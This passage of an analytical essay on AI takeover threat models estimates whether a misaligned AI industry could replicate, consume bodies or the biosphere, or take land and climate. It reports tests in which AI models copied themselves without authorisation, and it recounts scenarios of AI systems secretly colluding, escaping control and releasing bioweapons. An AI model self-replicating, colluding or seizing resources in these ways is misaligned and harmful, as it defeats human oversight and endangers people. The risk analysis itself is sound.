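A program is much easier to copy than a robot because copying it uses up no metal. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan and colleagues, 2025) asked AI systems built on language models from eight families to copy themselves without a detailed procedure or help, and some succeeded. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites a 2026 follow-up by Air and colleagues in which models made unauthorised copies of themselves.

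Success in a test doesn't mean a model could spread and survive outside one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the skills a model would need to do this. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* gives its results from late 2025. Several of these skills were improving, but only in controlled and simplified settings. The models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at setting up a copy and keeping it running.

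In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic warned that small models might be able to copy themselves onto cheap internet-connected devices within months. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, the numbers set during training, struggled to complete the whole process, according to The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026). In one experiment, researchers ran a small model across 15 cheap television boxes. Critics quoted in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) objected that the experiments were simplified, that the controlling model ran elsewhere, and that none of this was self-replication.

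If models do learn to spread in this way, shutting them down will become much harder, and Fix's reassurance will be somewhat less convincing. But a program running on a million devices would still need people to make those devices, generate the electricity and replace the hardware as it fails, just as a program in one data centre does.

### How fast could a robot industry grow?

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect industry to grow in three stages if AI can do all the thinking it requires. In the first, AI tells human workers what to do and how to do it better, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and factories build more factories without human help. They estimate that with present-day physical technology, such an industry could copy itself about once a year. The third stage is nanotechnology,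 in which tiny machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. Ecophagy, the consumption of the biosphere by self-copying machines, would require machines of this third kind.

People remain indispensable throughout the first stage, so an AI that destroyed them then would destroy its own industry. In the second stage machines no longer need people, but to reach it AI must learn to do physical work. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that AI will learn this quickly, because an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Directing a robot through its cameras does resemble remote work, but somebody must first build robots with hands good enough for the job, and the simple humanoid in Denain and Rivière's estimates doesn't have them.

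An industry that doubled every year would take ten years to grow about a thousandfold, while one that doubled every week would take ten weeks. The machines in the third stage don't exist, so the estimate of their doubling time relies on indirect evidence. It rests partly on how fast small organisms multiply and partly on experience curves, which describe how manufacturing tends to get cheaper by a steady percentage each time total past output doubles.

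The one-year estimate is easier to check against experience. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic for a robot factory in China if cost is not a constraint, but they found that comparable projects elsewhere usually take two years or more. A whole industry that doubled every year would also have to double its mines, power stations and chip plants. Even if all of these went up as fast as a Chinese car plant, building them would take most of the year.

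Output of some goods has grown faster than that in wartime. During the Second World War, American output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year and output of tanks about 4.5-fold. But the government did this by converting car factories and redirecting materials and workers from the rest of the economy. An industry that has to double as a whole has no larger economy to draw on, unless it takes over the one that feeds and houses people. A misaligned AI trying to grow quickly might therefore seize people's factories and power stations well before it ran short of land or ore.

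Some readers of Davidson and Hadshar thought the estimates were too cautious. One commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* asked why the doubling times of living things should limit machines, since nobody would treat a cheetah's speed as the upper limit for a robot. David Manheim objected to the assumption that workers' productivity follows a bell curve. If the best workers are many times better than the average, an AI that brought everyone up to their standard would raise output by more than Davidson and Hadshar estimated.

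Growth may also be slower or end sooner. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling and the limits that natural resources would set. A comment on *The Industrial Explosion* cites a historical argument, attributed to Epoch AI, that very fast growth might continue for roughly a thirtyfold increase before it ran into bottlenecks. At one doubling a year, that would take about five years.

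A single job that machines can't do could slow everything else. If people still had to make the chips, and each robot needed a fixed number of them, the number of robots couldn't grow faster than chip output in the long run, however quickly robots could assemble one another. The people who made the chips could also stop that growth by refusing to supply any.

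## Could machines live by consuming people and other organisms?

An animal that eats another gets both fuel and building material from it. Machines could do the same in principle, and engineers have already built small robots that run on dead flies. Whether a powerful machine would consume human bodies depends on how much energy and useful material they contain, and on what it could get elsewhere.

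### Robots that run on food

Around 2000, engineers in Bristol, England, set out to build SlugBot, a robot predator that would hunt slugs at night in fields of winter wheat. The University of the West of England's *Towards True Robot Autonomy* explains that slugs are plentiful pests, have no hard shell or skeleton, and are relatively easy to catch. The robot scanned the ground with a 1.5-metre arm under red light, which makes slugs look bright and grass dark. It told slugs from stones by their long, thin shape. It was to carry its catch to a stationary tank, where bacteria would turn the slugs into methane and a fuel cell would turn the methane into electricity for the robot's batteries.

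By May 2001 the prototype could find slugs and "almost collect" them, although the laboratory tests used a plastic slug. According to The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot*, the digester and fuel cell were never going to produce enough energy to keep the robot working.

The group then moved the digestion on board. Its EcoBots use microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria break down food and release electrons. The electrons flow through a circuit, where they can do work, and then combine with oxygen and hydrogen ions to form water. EcoBot-I ran on sugar until toxic by-products stopped it.

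Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues (2006), in *Energetically autonomous robots*, put one dead fly in each of the eight fuel cells of a robot called EcoBot-II. The robot charged for about 14 minutes, rolled about two centimetres towards a lamp and transmitted a temperature reading. It repeated this cycle for up to 12 days and covered about two metres. The eight flies held 701 joules, of which the robot used 9.5 joules (1.35%) in 264 hours. Its average power was ten millionths of a watt, while a humanoid robot draws several hundred watts.

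EcoBot-II's main difficulty was that its bacteria were slow, not that they couldn't digest animals. The robot did better on flies than on anything else, although Smithsonian Magazine's *Living Off the Land* had described the breakdown of animal protein and fat as an unsolved problem for "flesh-eating robots". It took about six hours to travel half a metre on flies, nearly eight on rotten peach and fifteen on sugar. In bench tests, the same kind of fuel cell turned about 16% of the flies' energy into electricity, but those tests lasted 27 days.

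People also had to load the flies and moisten the electrodes. EcoBot-III, finished in 2010, had an artificial gut, 48 fuel cells and a pump that expelled its waste once a day. It moved along a track between waste water, which was its food, and clean water. It ran for seven days before a pump broke, and in that time it did nothing but feed itself. Its designers hoped that later robots could work in sewers or under water, where solar panels are useless.

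A project to develop a much larger machine led to a rumour that the American military was building a robot to eat corpses. The project, called the Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot (EATR), was sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Robotic Technology Inc.'s *EATR* describes a robotic military truck with an arm that could cut up vegetation with a circular saw and feed it into a combustion chamber. The heat would drive an engine, which would charge a battery.

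In July 2009, news sites reported that the robot would feed on human bodies. The engine's maker, Cyclone Power Technologies (2009), replied that "this robot is strictly vegetarian" and would run on twigs, grass clippings and wood chips. The company also pointed out that desecrating the dead is a war crime. This reply described what the makers intended, but Cyclone also advertised the engine as able to run on virtually any fuel, and a furnace that burns wood and cooking oil would also burn a dried body.

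According to Biodiesel Magazine, the developers projected that EATR would need 3 to 12 pounds of dry vegetation (1.4 to 5.4 kilograms) to generate a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Dry wood holds about 19 megajoules per kilogram, so the robot would have converted between 3.5% and 14% of the energy in its fuel into electricity. But in the first demonstration the engine would not drive the truck. The developers expected a prototype by April 2011. Robotic Technology Inc.'s project page, *Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot (EATR) Project*, still describes the work as advancing towards commercialisation and mentions no finished robot.

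### The energy in a human body

Better engineering could make such robots far more efficient, but no machine can get more energy out of a body than the body contains. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, a study of machines that eat living things, Freitas (2000) gives the energy content of fat as 39 megajoules per kilogram and that of animal protein as 18.

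Suppose the average person, counting children, weighs 50 kilograms and carries 9 kilograms of fat and 8 of protein. The fat holds 351 megajoules and the protein 144, or about 500 in total. Nearly all the rest of the body is water and bone mineral, which don't burn. A human body holds about as much energy as 26 kilograms of dry firewood. EATR's developers expected it to drive 100 miles on 150 pounds of vegetation, so one body would have taken the truck about 39 miles, or less if it had to use some of the energy to dry the body first. A power station that turned 30% of the body's energy into electricity would produce about 42 kilowatt-hours, worth around seven dollars at American household prices.

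Keeping people alive as a source of power, as the machines do in the film *The Matrix*, would be a worse way to get energy. A living person gives off about 100 watts of heat, but all of that energy comes from food. By the age of eighteen, a person has eaten roughly 50,000 megajoules of food to build a body that holds 500. A machine would get about a hundred times as much energy from burning the food as from burning the body. The only energy worth considering is in the bodies that already exist, and a machine could collect it only once.

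The bodies of all 8.3 billion people contain about 4.2 exajoules of energy (an exajoule is a trillion megajoules). The world uses about 620 exajoules a year, so this would meet its present energy needs for two and a half days. The Earth intercepts 0.175 exajoules of sunlight every second, so it receives the same amount from the Sun in 24 seconds.

### Forests, coal and sunlight

The rest of the living world holds about 5,000 times as much energy as people do. Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated in 2018 that all living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, most of it in plants. Dry biomass is about half carbon, so its total mass is about 1,100 billion tonnes. Burning it all would release about 21,000 exajoules, at 19 megajoules per kilogram. The Earth intercepts about 15,000 exajoules of sunlight a day, so the whole biosphere holds about as much energy as a day and a half of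 sunlight.

Freitas's estimate was nearly five times higher, at about 100,000 exajoules. Freitas used an older figure for the biosphere's carbon, twice as large as Bar-On's, and applied the energy content of dry wood to the full weight of living things, much of which is water.

For land, these figures roughly support Soares's estimate in *But why would the AI kill us?* that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on it. He warned that the number came from memory. The land carries about 470 billion tonnes of living carbon on 149 million square kilometres, or 3.2 kilograms per square metre. That is about 6.3 kilograms of dry matter, which holds 120 megajoules. Sunlight at ground level averages about 185 watts per square metre over day and night, or 16 megajoules a day, so the ratio is about 7.5 to one. Freitas's figures give ten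 to one, but they count only the visible part of sunlight.

For the planet as a whole, the ratio is much lower. Spread over the entire surface, including the oceans, the biosphere holds 41 megajoules per square metre, about two and a half times a day's sunlight at ground level. (The earlier figure of a day and a half is lower because it counts all the sunlight that reaches the top of the atmosphere, and only about half of that gets to the ground.)

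Sunlight also arrives every day, while biomass can be burned only once. A power station that is 30% efficient would get 36 megajoules of electricity from the biomass on an average square metre of land. A solar panel that is 20% efficient would produce 3.2 megajoules a day on the same area, so its total output would pass the power station's on the twelfth day. Waiting for the plants to grow back would help very little, because photosynthesis stores less than a thousandth of the sunlight that the Earth intercepts. A machine that needed energy over the long run would therefore get more from putting solar panels on the land than from burning the plants that grow there.

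Biomass could still be useful as fuel for a fast-growing machine industry, but coal would be better. A solar panel takes around a year to generate as much energy as went into making it, so an industry that doubled every year would need a great deal of energy before its new panels had generated that much. Freitas estimated that the world's coal, including undiscovered deposits, contains 10,000 to 20,000 billion tonnes of carbon, 18 to 36 times as much as all living things. Coal also lies in thick seams and needs little drying, and the mines and railways to extract and move it already exist.

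### The materials in a human body

A fox can build its own muscle out of a rabbit because both animals' proteins are made of the same twenty amino acids. A machine of steel, copper and silicon could not build its parts from a rabbit or a person in this way. Silicon makes up 28% of the Earth's crust by weight and less than 0.03% of the human body, according to Freitas. Aluminium is about 800,000 times as concentrated in the crust as in the body. A person contains about three grams of iron, so all of humanity contains some 25,000 tonnes, which is the weight of steel the world's steelworks make in seven minutes.

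Bodies are richer than average rock in a few elements, with about 700 times as much carbon by weight, nearly 300 times as much nitrogen and six times as much phosphorus. But a machine could get these elements elsewhere. Nitrogen makes up most of the air. Humanity's bodies contain about 95 million tonnes of carbon, which is about as much as coal miners dig up in a week. They also contain about three million tonnes of phosphorus, roughly a month's output from the world's phosphate mines, so a machine short of phosphorus would do better to seize a mine, such as one in Morocco.

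Living things would be a more attractive resource for a machine made mostly of carbon, because they are unusual in supplying both carbon and the energy to work with it. Freitas wrote that biomass would be "a valuable ore" for such machines, which he envisioned as microscopic and able to copy themselves.

### Ecophagy

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who did much to popularise molecular nanotechnology, warned about such machines in the book *Engines of Creation* (1986). Artificial "plants" no more efficient than solar cells could crowd out real ones and fill the world with foliage that nothing can eat. Tough artificial "bacteria" that could eat anything might spread on the wind and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Only the bacteria would consume people, since the plants would starve them by taking the light their crops need. Both became known as grey goo, though Freitas preferred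 the term ecophagy.

Freitas estimated how fast ecophagy could go. The smallest machine able to live on biomass would need about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in about 100 seconds. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes, and each can digest only certain foods. Starting from a single machine, about 110 doublings would use up all the carbon in the biosphere, which would take about three hours at 100 seconds per doubling.

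Travel time and shortages of some elements would slow the machines down. Wind would take about a month to carry them around the world from one starting point, although an attacker who released them at a million sites could cut this to 40 minutes. The designs that existed in 2000 contained much more sulphur than living things do, and gathering it might make copying up to 41 times slower.

Waste heat sets a firmer limit. Drexler had estimated that building things out of carbon in this way would release about 100 megajoules for each kilogram of product. The Earth can shed extra heat only by warming up and radiating more into space. Freitas calculated that machines working slowly enough to warm the planet by 4°C would take about 20 months to finish, while machines that warmed it by 19°C could finish in about seven months. If they made their final doubling in 12 days, the average surface temperature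 would reach the boiling point of water. In the seven-month case, heat would begin to slow them when they weighed about 50 million tonnes, or 0.001% of all living matter. Freitas concluded that infrared satellites could detect the machines early enough for people to mount a defence.

Freitas's estimate of 20 months is probably too long. He applied Drexler's figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram to all living matter, but the figure was for finished product, and less than a quarter of living matter is carbon that could go into it. On that basis, the last doubling would release 500,000 exajoules of heat, five times as much as Freitas thought burning the entire biosphere could release. The machines would have to get the rest from another source. Sunlight would add no heat, because the calculation already assumes that the Earth absorbs all the sunlight that reaches it. If the only extra heat were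 the 21,000 exajoules in the biosphere, the Earth could radiate it away at 4°C of warming in about 24 days. As Freitas acknowledged, the machines might run out of fuel before they had used all the carbon, but a defender would have weeks rather than 20 months to respond.

Another of Freitas's scenarios leaves even less time. Machines made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen could grow in the air, using carbon dioxide as material and sunlight as power. By the time they blocked 1% of the sunlight, which the instruments of 2000 could have detected, they would be about three and a half hours from covering the whole sky. Freitas proposed sweeping them up with nets carried by other tiny robots, but one sweep of the atmosphere would take about 24 hours. Improved dust counters might detect the cloud at a hundred-millionth of its full mass, but at the growth rate Freitas assumed,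 that would still leave only about 14 hours. The machines' growth would slow once they began to shade one another, so the nets could eventually catch up, and a few days of darkness would not kill most people.

The defence could be dangerous too. To protect living cells from sabotage, Freitas imagined about 10²¹ monitoring robots that would inspect every cell of every plant, animal and fungus about once a year. Bill Joy objected to the idea of a protective "nanoshield", as Freitas and Ralph Merkle noted in their 2004 book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. If a misaligned AI took over the fleet, the results would be terrible, because the robots would already have access to every living cell.

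### Could anyone build such a machine?

All these calculations assume machines that nobody has built. A critic on the website Edge wrote that Joy and Freitas were discussing a technology so distant that "even the word infancy would be premature". Freitas agreed that the machines would be very hard to make. An omnivorous replicator would have to digest materials as chemically different as wood, fur, leaves and bone, and Freitas thought one was highly unlikely to arise purely by accident.

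The chemist Richard Smalley went further in a published exchange with Drexler in 2003. He argued that no robotic hand could assemble things atom by atom, because its fingers would also be made of atoms and would be too thick and sticky for the work. Drexler replied that enzymes and ribosomes, the cell's own molecular machines, assemble molecules without fingers. Smalley answered that these work in water and can't make steel or silicon crystals.

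Bacteria are the best evidence on both sides. They show that a microscopic machine can copy itself from material it finds around it. But after more than three billion years of evolution, no bacterium can eat everything, and none copies itself in close to 100 seconds. Evolution never produced a jet engine, so it may also have missed replicator designs that an engineer could find. Still, the three-hour figure rests on design studies alone until someone builds a replicator that outperforms bacteria. A replicator limited to the kind of chemistry Smalley considered possible would resemble a new microbe, and people might be able to fight it as they fight other microbes.

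Drexler later complained, in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), that fear of runaway replicators had hampered public debate and drawn attention away from more serious issues. He had just published a paper with Chris Phoenix, *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which argued that nanotechnology doesn't need self-replicating machines. A replicator that lives in the wild must find and digest its own food, move about and carry a complete set of instructions. A factory fixed to a bench needs to do none of this if it gets purified chemicals through a pipe and instructions from a computer. It would be simpler and more efficient, and it could still make the parts for a second factory, so production could grow exponentially.

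This is a good reason not to expect ecophagy as an industrial accident. It is less reassuring about a superintelligence that wanted to build a replicator, since Drexler accepted that the laws of physics allow one. But by the same argument, a superintelligence that wanted computers or spacecraft would get them more efficiently from factories than from machines foraging in the woods. Free-roaming replicators would be most useful to it as a weapon. Freitas considered this case too, and found it harder to defend against, because the machines could multiply in secret to a certain number, then stop copying themselves and start destroying. They would kill people as part of a conflict rather than for the energy in their bodies.

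### Whether the harvest would pay

So far, bodies look like a poor source of resources. An AI indifferent to people might still harvest them if they passed Benson-Tilsen and Soares's test, which is whether harvesting them yields more resources than it uses up.

Human bodies would probably pass that test if the machines processed many at once. A gas-fired crematorium uses roughly 1,000 megajoules per body, twice the energy the body contains, but it heats a large brick chamber to burn one body at a time. Evaporating the water in a 50-kilogram body takes only about 75 megajoules. The energy needed to catch people who run, hide and shoot back is much harder to estimate. Trees would pass more easily because they can't flee or fight back.

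But the test leaves out what else the machines could be doing. A robot that spends a day collecting bodies can't spend that day mining coal or installing solar panels. While robots are scarce, an AI would get more energy from that other work, because a person's body holds no more energy than a small stack of firewood. Bodies would be worth collecting only once the AI had robots to spare, and by then it would have far more energy from other sources.

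Suppose the AI's industry had grown to capture 1% of the sunlight that the Earth intercepts, which is nearly 90 times the world's present energy use. Burning the whole biosphere would then release as much energy as the industry captured in about 140 days. An AI racing against a rival might have a strong reason to take that energy, and it could do so without attacking anyone directly. People would still be able to breathe, because the fire would use up only about 0.1% of the oxygen in the air, but no crops would be left and nearly everyone would starve.

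Burning every human body as well would add about 40 minutes' worth of energy. In the discussion under Soares's post, Christiano called even the energy of the whole biosphere a rounding error compared with what else an AI would give up by sparing people. An AI with no concern for people might still burn the bodies if collecting them took less energy than it yielded, but almost any reason to leave people alone would outweigh so small a gain.

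## Could machine industry take the land, light and climate people need?

An average person's food comes from about 0.2 hectares of cropland, plus some pasture. A solar farm on that cropland would generate about 20 kilowatts, averaged over day and night. In a little over two hours, the solar farm would produce as much electricity as a power station could get from burning the person's body. So a machine with no use for human bodies might still have a use for the places where people live and grow food.

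People have already crowded out other mammals, mostly without meaning to. Rollo notes in *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat* that humans and their livestock now make up 95% of the world's mammals by weight, and suggests that a superintelligence looking for materials and energy could crowd out people in the same way.

### Where the needs overlap

| | One person | Machine industry | Overlap |
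|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | About 10 megajoules of food a day, or 120 watts | Electricity: several hundred watts for a humanoid robot, a gigawatt for a very large data centre | Indirect, through sunlit land |
| Land | About 0.2 hectares of cropland, plus pasture | Solar farms, mines, factories | Strong on flat, sunny ground |
| Fresh water | 2 to 3 litres a day to drink, and around 3,000 litres to grow a day's food | Cooling and chip-making | Local, since air or seawater can also cool machines |
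| Temperature | A wet-bulb temperature (a measure of humid heat) below about 35°C | Chips run at 60 to 80°C and need somewhere cooler to send their heat | Strong, because machines can tolerate a hotter planet |
| Air | Oxygen at half its sea-level pressure or more | None, and oxygen rusts machines | Weak |
| Materials | Nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium for crops | Silicon, iron, aluminium, copper | Weak |

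Feeding people takes a great deal of land because crops capture sunlight inefficiently. The food humanity eats supplies about one terawatt, a twentieth of the power people use for everything else, but growing it takes about 16 million square kilometres of cropland.

Air is the least threatened of these resources. Burning all the coal that Freitas thought the Earth might contain would use up 2 to 4% of the oxygen in the atmosphere, which would affect breathing about as much as moving a few hundred metres uphill. The warming would be far more dangerous. Machines can work in heat that would kill people, so a machine industry might have no reason of its own to limit warming to a level people could survive.

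### What data centres use now

Nearly all the resources that AI uses today go into data centres and the power stations behind them. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA). That was 1.7% of the 28,600 terawatt-hours used worldwide, a total given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The data-centre figure includes those that run email, video and banking. Electricity use grew by 17% in 2025 across all data centres and by 50% in those focused on AI. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030.

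Their share of the world's water is smaller. In 2025 the IEA estimated that data centres accounted for about 560 billion litres a year, including water used by power stations and chip factories on their behalf. That is about 0.014% of the fresh water people take from rivers, lakes and aquifers. The sites themselves probably cover a few hundred square kilometres, since a gigawatt campus needs only a few. If solar farms powered all the world's data centres, they would cover about 5,500 square kilometres, roughly the area of Brunei. (This assumes 10 watts per square metre of ground, a typical yield for a solar farm with gaps between its rows of panels.)

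These averages include places where the pressure is severe. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, and by then the grid operator had almost stopped accepting new ones around Dublin. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. In Louisiana, three new gas plants will power a Meta data centre. A 2025 article in The Nation objected that the plants are built to run for 30 years in a state where heat already kills people and rising seas are making homes uninsurable.

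The IEA found that communities were increasingly resisting data centres, but that new demand doesn't always raise electricity prices. Where a grid has spare capacity, a large, steady customer can lower prices by sharing the grid's fixed costs. Some of the alarm about heat is also misplaced. Satellites show warmer ground around data centres, but Masley calculated that their exhaust heat could explain at most 3% of the reported warming.

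None of this threatens humanity's food supply, but these disputes show that machines already need the same power lines and reservoirs as people, and that people can still refuse a permit.

### How many doublings?

Data centres draw about 55 gigawatts on average. Total human energy use averages about 20 terawatts, or 633 exajoules a year according to IEA figures cited in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026). That is about 360 times as much, so data centres' power use would have to double between eight and nine times to match it. At 2025's growth rate of 17% a year, this would take about 37 years. A robot industry that doubled every year, as some forecasters expect, would take less than nine.

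Even then, machines need not have taken much land. Solar farms producing 20 terawatts would cover about two million square kilometres, roughly the area of Mexico, or 1.3% of the world's land. Each further doubling of demand for power would double that area. After about three more doublings, the solar farms could fill nine tenths of the world's cropland, if the machines put them there.

Present trends are a poor guide to whether growth will go that far. The IEA describes shortages of gas turbines, grid connections and computer memory, and expects the memory shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. It also estimates that economic growth driven by AI would raise world energy demand by only 1 to 4% in 2035. Those forecasts assume an economy that still depends on human workers, so they are of little use for predicting one in which robots build the turbines. *Explosive growth from AI automation*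 (2023), a review, concluded that basic physical limits are too distant to stop such growth early. Growth could therefore destroy the climate people need long before it reached those limits.

### The heat limit

Waste heat, which would slow Freitas's microscopic replicators, would also limit an ordinary machine industry, because nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculated how much extra heat a planet like the Earth could take. Human energy use now adds about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases people have added trap 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much, so today's waste heat hardly affects the global climate.

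A warmer planet radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Balbi and Lingam's formula is

ΔT / T₀ = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^¼ − 1

where ΔT is the warming, T₀ is the starting temperature (288 kelvin, or 15°C), and Q is the added heat per square metre. S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre, and A is the share of it that the Earth reflects, about 0.3. The Earth therefore absorbs an average of 238 watts per square metre. At 10 degrees warmer it would radiate 14.6% more, so keeping it there would take 35 watts per square metre of added heat. That is nearly 900 times what people produce now.

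Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018) found in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* that 12 degrees of warming would take 22,000 terawatts, close to the 21,500 the formula gives.

The real limit is probably lower, because the formula leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, which traps more heat. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 4 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by about 3 degrees, or about one degree for every 1.3 watts. If waste heat triggered the same feedbacks, 10 degrees of warming would take about 13 watts per square metre, or 330 times present energy use. An industry that started with the energy use of today's data centres would reach that level after about 17 doublings, or 18 without the feedbacks.

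At one doubling a year, people would have nearly two decades, but at one a week, which some writers think nanotechnology might allow, they would have about four months. The oceans would delay the warming by some weeks, but MIRI's scenario, in which an industry's heat makes the Earth uninhabitable within months, is arithmetically possible if such machines can be built.

Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that rapid warming of about 6 degrees could cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity, and that 10 to 12 degrees would make large regions too hot for people. Ten degrees would probably kill billions, mostly through failed harvests, but it would not necessarily cause human extinction, because Antarctica and northern Siberia would still be cool enough to live in. Balbi and Lingam's last threshold is about 42 degrees, at which the planet could begin to lose its water to space. By their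 formula, keeping the Earth that hot would take over 4,000 times present energy use.

Nachtrieb and Smith chose a much higher limit, the boiling point of water, and calculated that energy use growing at 15% a year would heat the Earth's surface to that point in 67 years. DSHR (2026), in *The Kelvin Limit*, rightly objected that the Earth would become uninhabitable long before then. With a limit of 10 degrees of warming and no feedbacks, the same growth would take only 45 years. But both figures assume that all the world's energy use grows at 15% a year, and only data centres, which use 0.3% of the total, are growing that fast. If only their energy use kept growing at that rate, it would take about 85 years to warm the planet by 10 degrees.

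### Solar takes land, fusion takes the climate

The heat a machine industry adds to the Earth depends on its energy source. A fusion plant that turned 40% of its heat into electricity would add 2.5 units of heat for each unit of electricity, because the electricity also becomes heat once machines use it. If a satellite collected sunlight that would have missed the Earth and beamed the power down, it would add at least one unit of heat for each unit of electricity.

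A solar panel on the ground adds much less heat because most of the sunlight it absorbs would have warmed the ground anyway. The only new heat comes from light that the ground would have reflected. Whether solar power is "thermodynamically safe", as Zhu and Zhu (2026) call it in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, therefore depends on what the panels cover. Suppose a panel reflects 10% of the light and turns 20% into electricity. Over crops that reflect 20%, it adds about half a unit of heat for each unit of electricity. Over pale sand that reflects 40%, it adds one and a half units. If machines put panels on the Sahara instead of farmland, they would warm the planet more for each unit of electricity, though still less than fusion would.

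Solar panels covering all the world's land would generate about 5,500 terawatts, or 275 times present energy use. If they added half a unit of heat for each unit of electricity, they would warm the planet by about 1.6 degrees by Balbi and Lingam's formula, or about 4 with feedbacks. The loss of farmland, rather than the warming, would cause everyone to starve. Fusion plants could generate the same electricity on a small fraction of the land, but would warm the planet by 8 degrees by the same formula, and perhaps 20 with feedbacks.

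Coal would do more damage much sooner, because its carbon dioxide traps far more heat than burning it releases. An industry that used 20 times as much energy as people do now, all of it from coal, would each year emit about 1,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and warm the planet by roughly half a degree. It would have to mine 70 times as much coal as people do today, so this is a danger only if robots can expand mines very quickly. For now the trend is towards solar, which was the largest source of growth in the world's energy supply in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026).

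### Three ways the story has been told

Critch and Tsimerman tell the most detailed story in which people die mainly from habitat loss. Robots join the workforce in 2030 and eventually outnumber human voters. Pollution that doesn't affect machines poisons people in some regions. Solar panels displace crops, and most people starve within a few years after farming is abandoned worldwide.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that farming would be abandoned everywhere. In many places solar panels already earn more per acre than crops, and American solar developers often offer several times the rent that a crop farmer pays. Farms survive because demand for electricity is limited and there is plenty of other land. Solar farms on nine tenths of the world's cropland would produce about 144 terawatts, seven times all the energy people use now. To need that much within a few years of 2030,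 the robots would have to multiply far faster than once a year. They would also need a reason to use wheat fields before deserts, and governments would have to allow it.

In AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, American and Chinese AI systems secretly agree to replace themselves with a single misaligned successor. Governments give it special economic zones, where robots build factories that build more robots. By early 2030 the robots and factories fill the zones and large parts of the ocean. For about three months the machines expand around people, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Then the AI decides that people are in the way, releases biological weapons in major cities and sends drones after the survivors. The AI's motive is industrial expansion, but it kills people directly as obstacles rather than by taking the land,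 light or climate they need.

The expansion is too fast for the scenario's own growth rate. At the end of 2028 the zones are making a million robots a month, and their economy doubles in somewhat less than a year. That allows perhaps two doublings before early 2030. Solar farms on a tenth of the ocean would produce 18 times as much energy as people use now, and two doublings would leave the industry far short of that. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that later machines might grow much faster, perhaps like algae that double twice a day, so the story depends on a technological leap in 2029. Slower growth would only delay the conflict over land.

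In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, questioned a different step. He argued that the biological attack was far from certain to work if people also had powerful AI to defend them. This is a strong objection to the idea that a surprise attack would succeed in a world with many competing AI systems. It is weaker against the scenario as written, because by then the hostile AI has no rival and controls the armies, so a failed attack might only delay the outcome.

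Yudkowsky and Soares's book follows Sable, a model trained by a fictional company called Galvanic. Sable escapes and later builds a version of itself that specialises in biomedicine. A global pandemic follows in several waves, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes by the makers of a video based on the book. The pandemic makes people more dependent on AI, and machines take over more of their work. The survivors die from the loss of their habitat when a far more capable Sable uses the Earth for its own purposes.

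The weakest step here is the pandemic. It has to do enough damage that people hand their work over to machines, but not so much that it stops the mines, power stations and chip plants that Sable still needs. A superintelligence might manage this, but Sable is not yet superintelligent when it takes the risk. The ending also requires technology well beyond ordinary robots, because if industry doubled only once a year, the survivors would have years to see their habitat disappearing and fight back.

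### Could people stop it early?

A machine industry large enough to threaten the world's food would be hard to hide. The IEA already tracks the construction of AI data centres by satellite, and millions of square kilometres of new solar farms would be visible to anyone. Growth today also depends on people, since investors supply the money, councils grant the permits and grid operators connect the power. On 10 June, Bloomington, Indiana, became the first city to pass a resolution calling for a moratorium on artificial general intelligence, according to Rollo, a member of its council. The resolution can't stop an international industry, but it shows that people may object long before machines threaten their food.

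The faster machine industry grew, the less time a government would have to stop it from taking land. If solar farms for machines covered an eighth of a country's farmland, three more doublings would cover all of it. That would take 13 years at the recent growth rate of data centres, three years if the industry doubled annually, and three weeks if it doubled weekly. A government that still controlled its courts, police and power grid could stop the expansion in the first two cases, but in the third it might not decide what to do in time.

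People might also choose not to stop. A country that limited its robot industry could fall behind a rival that didn't, and in *AI 2027* the owners of the early zones become trillionaires, which makes it easy to get permission for more zones. But in all three scenarios, people lose power over the machines before the machines take most of their habitat. That order seems right if the growth takes years. In that case, the danger to land and climate comes mostly after people lose political or military control, so preventing it depends on keeping that control.

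### Deserts, oceans and orbit

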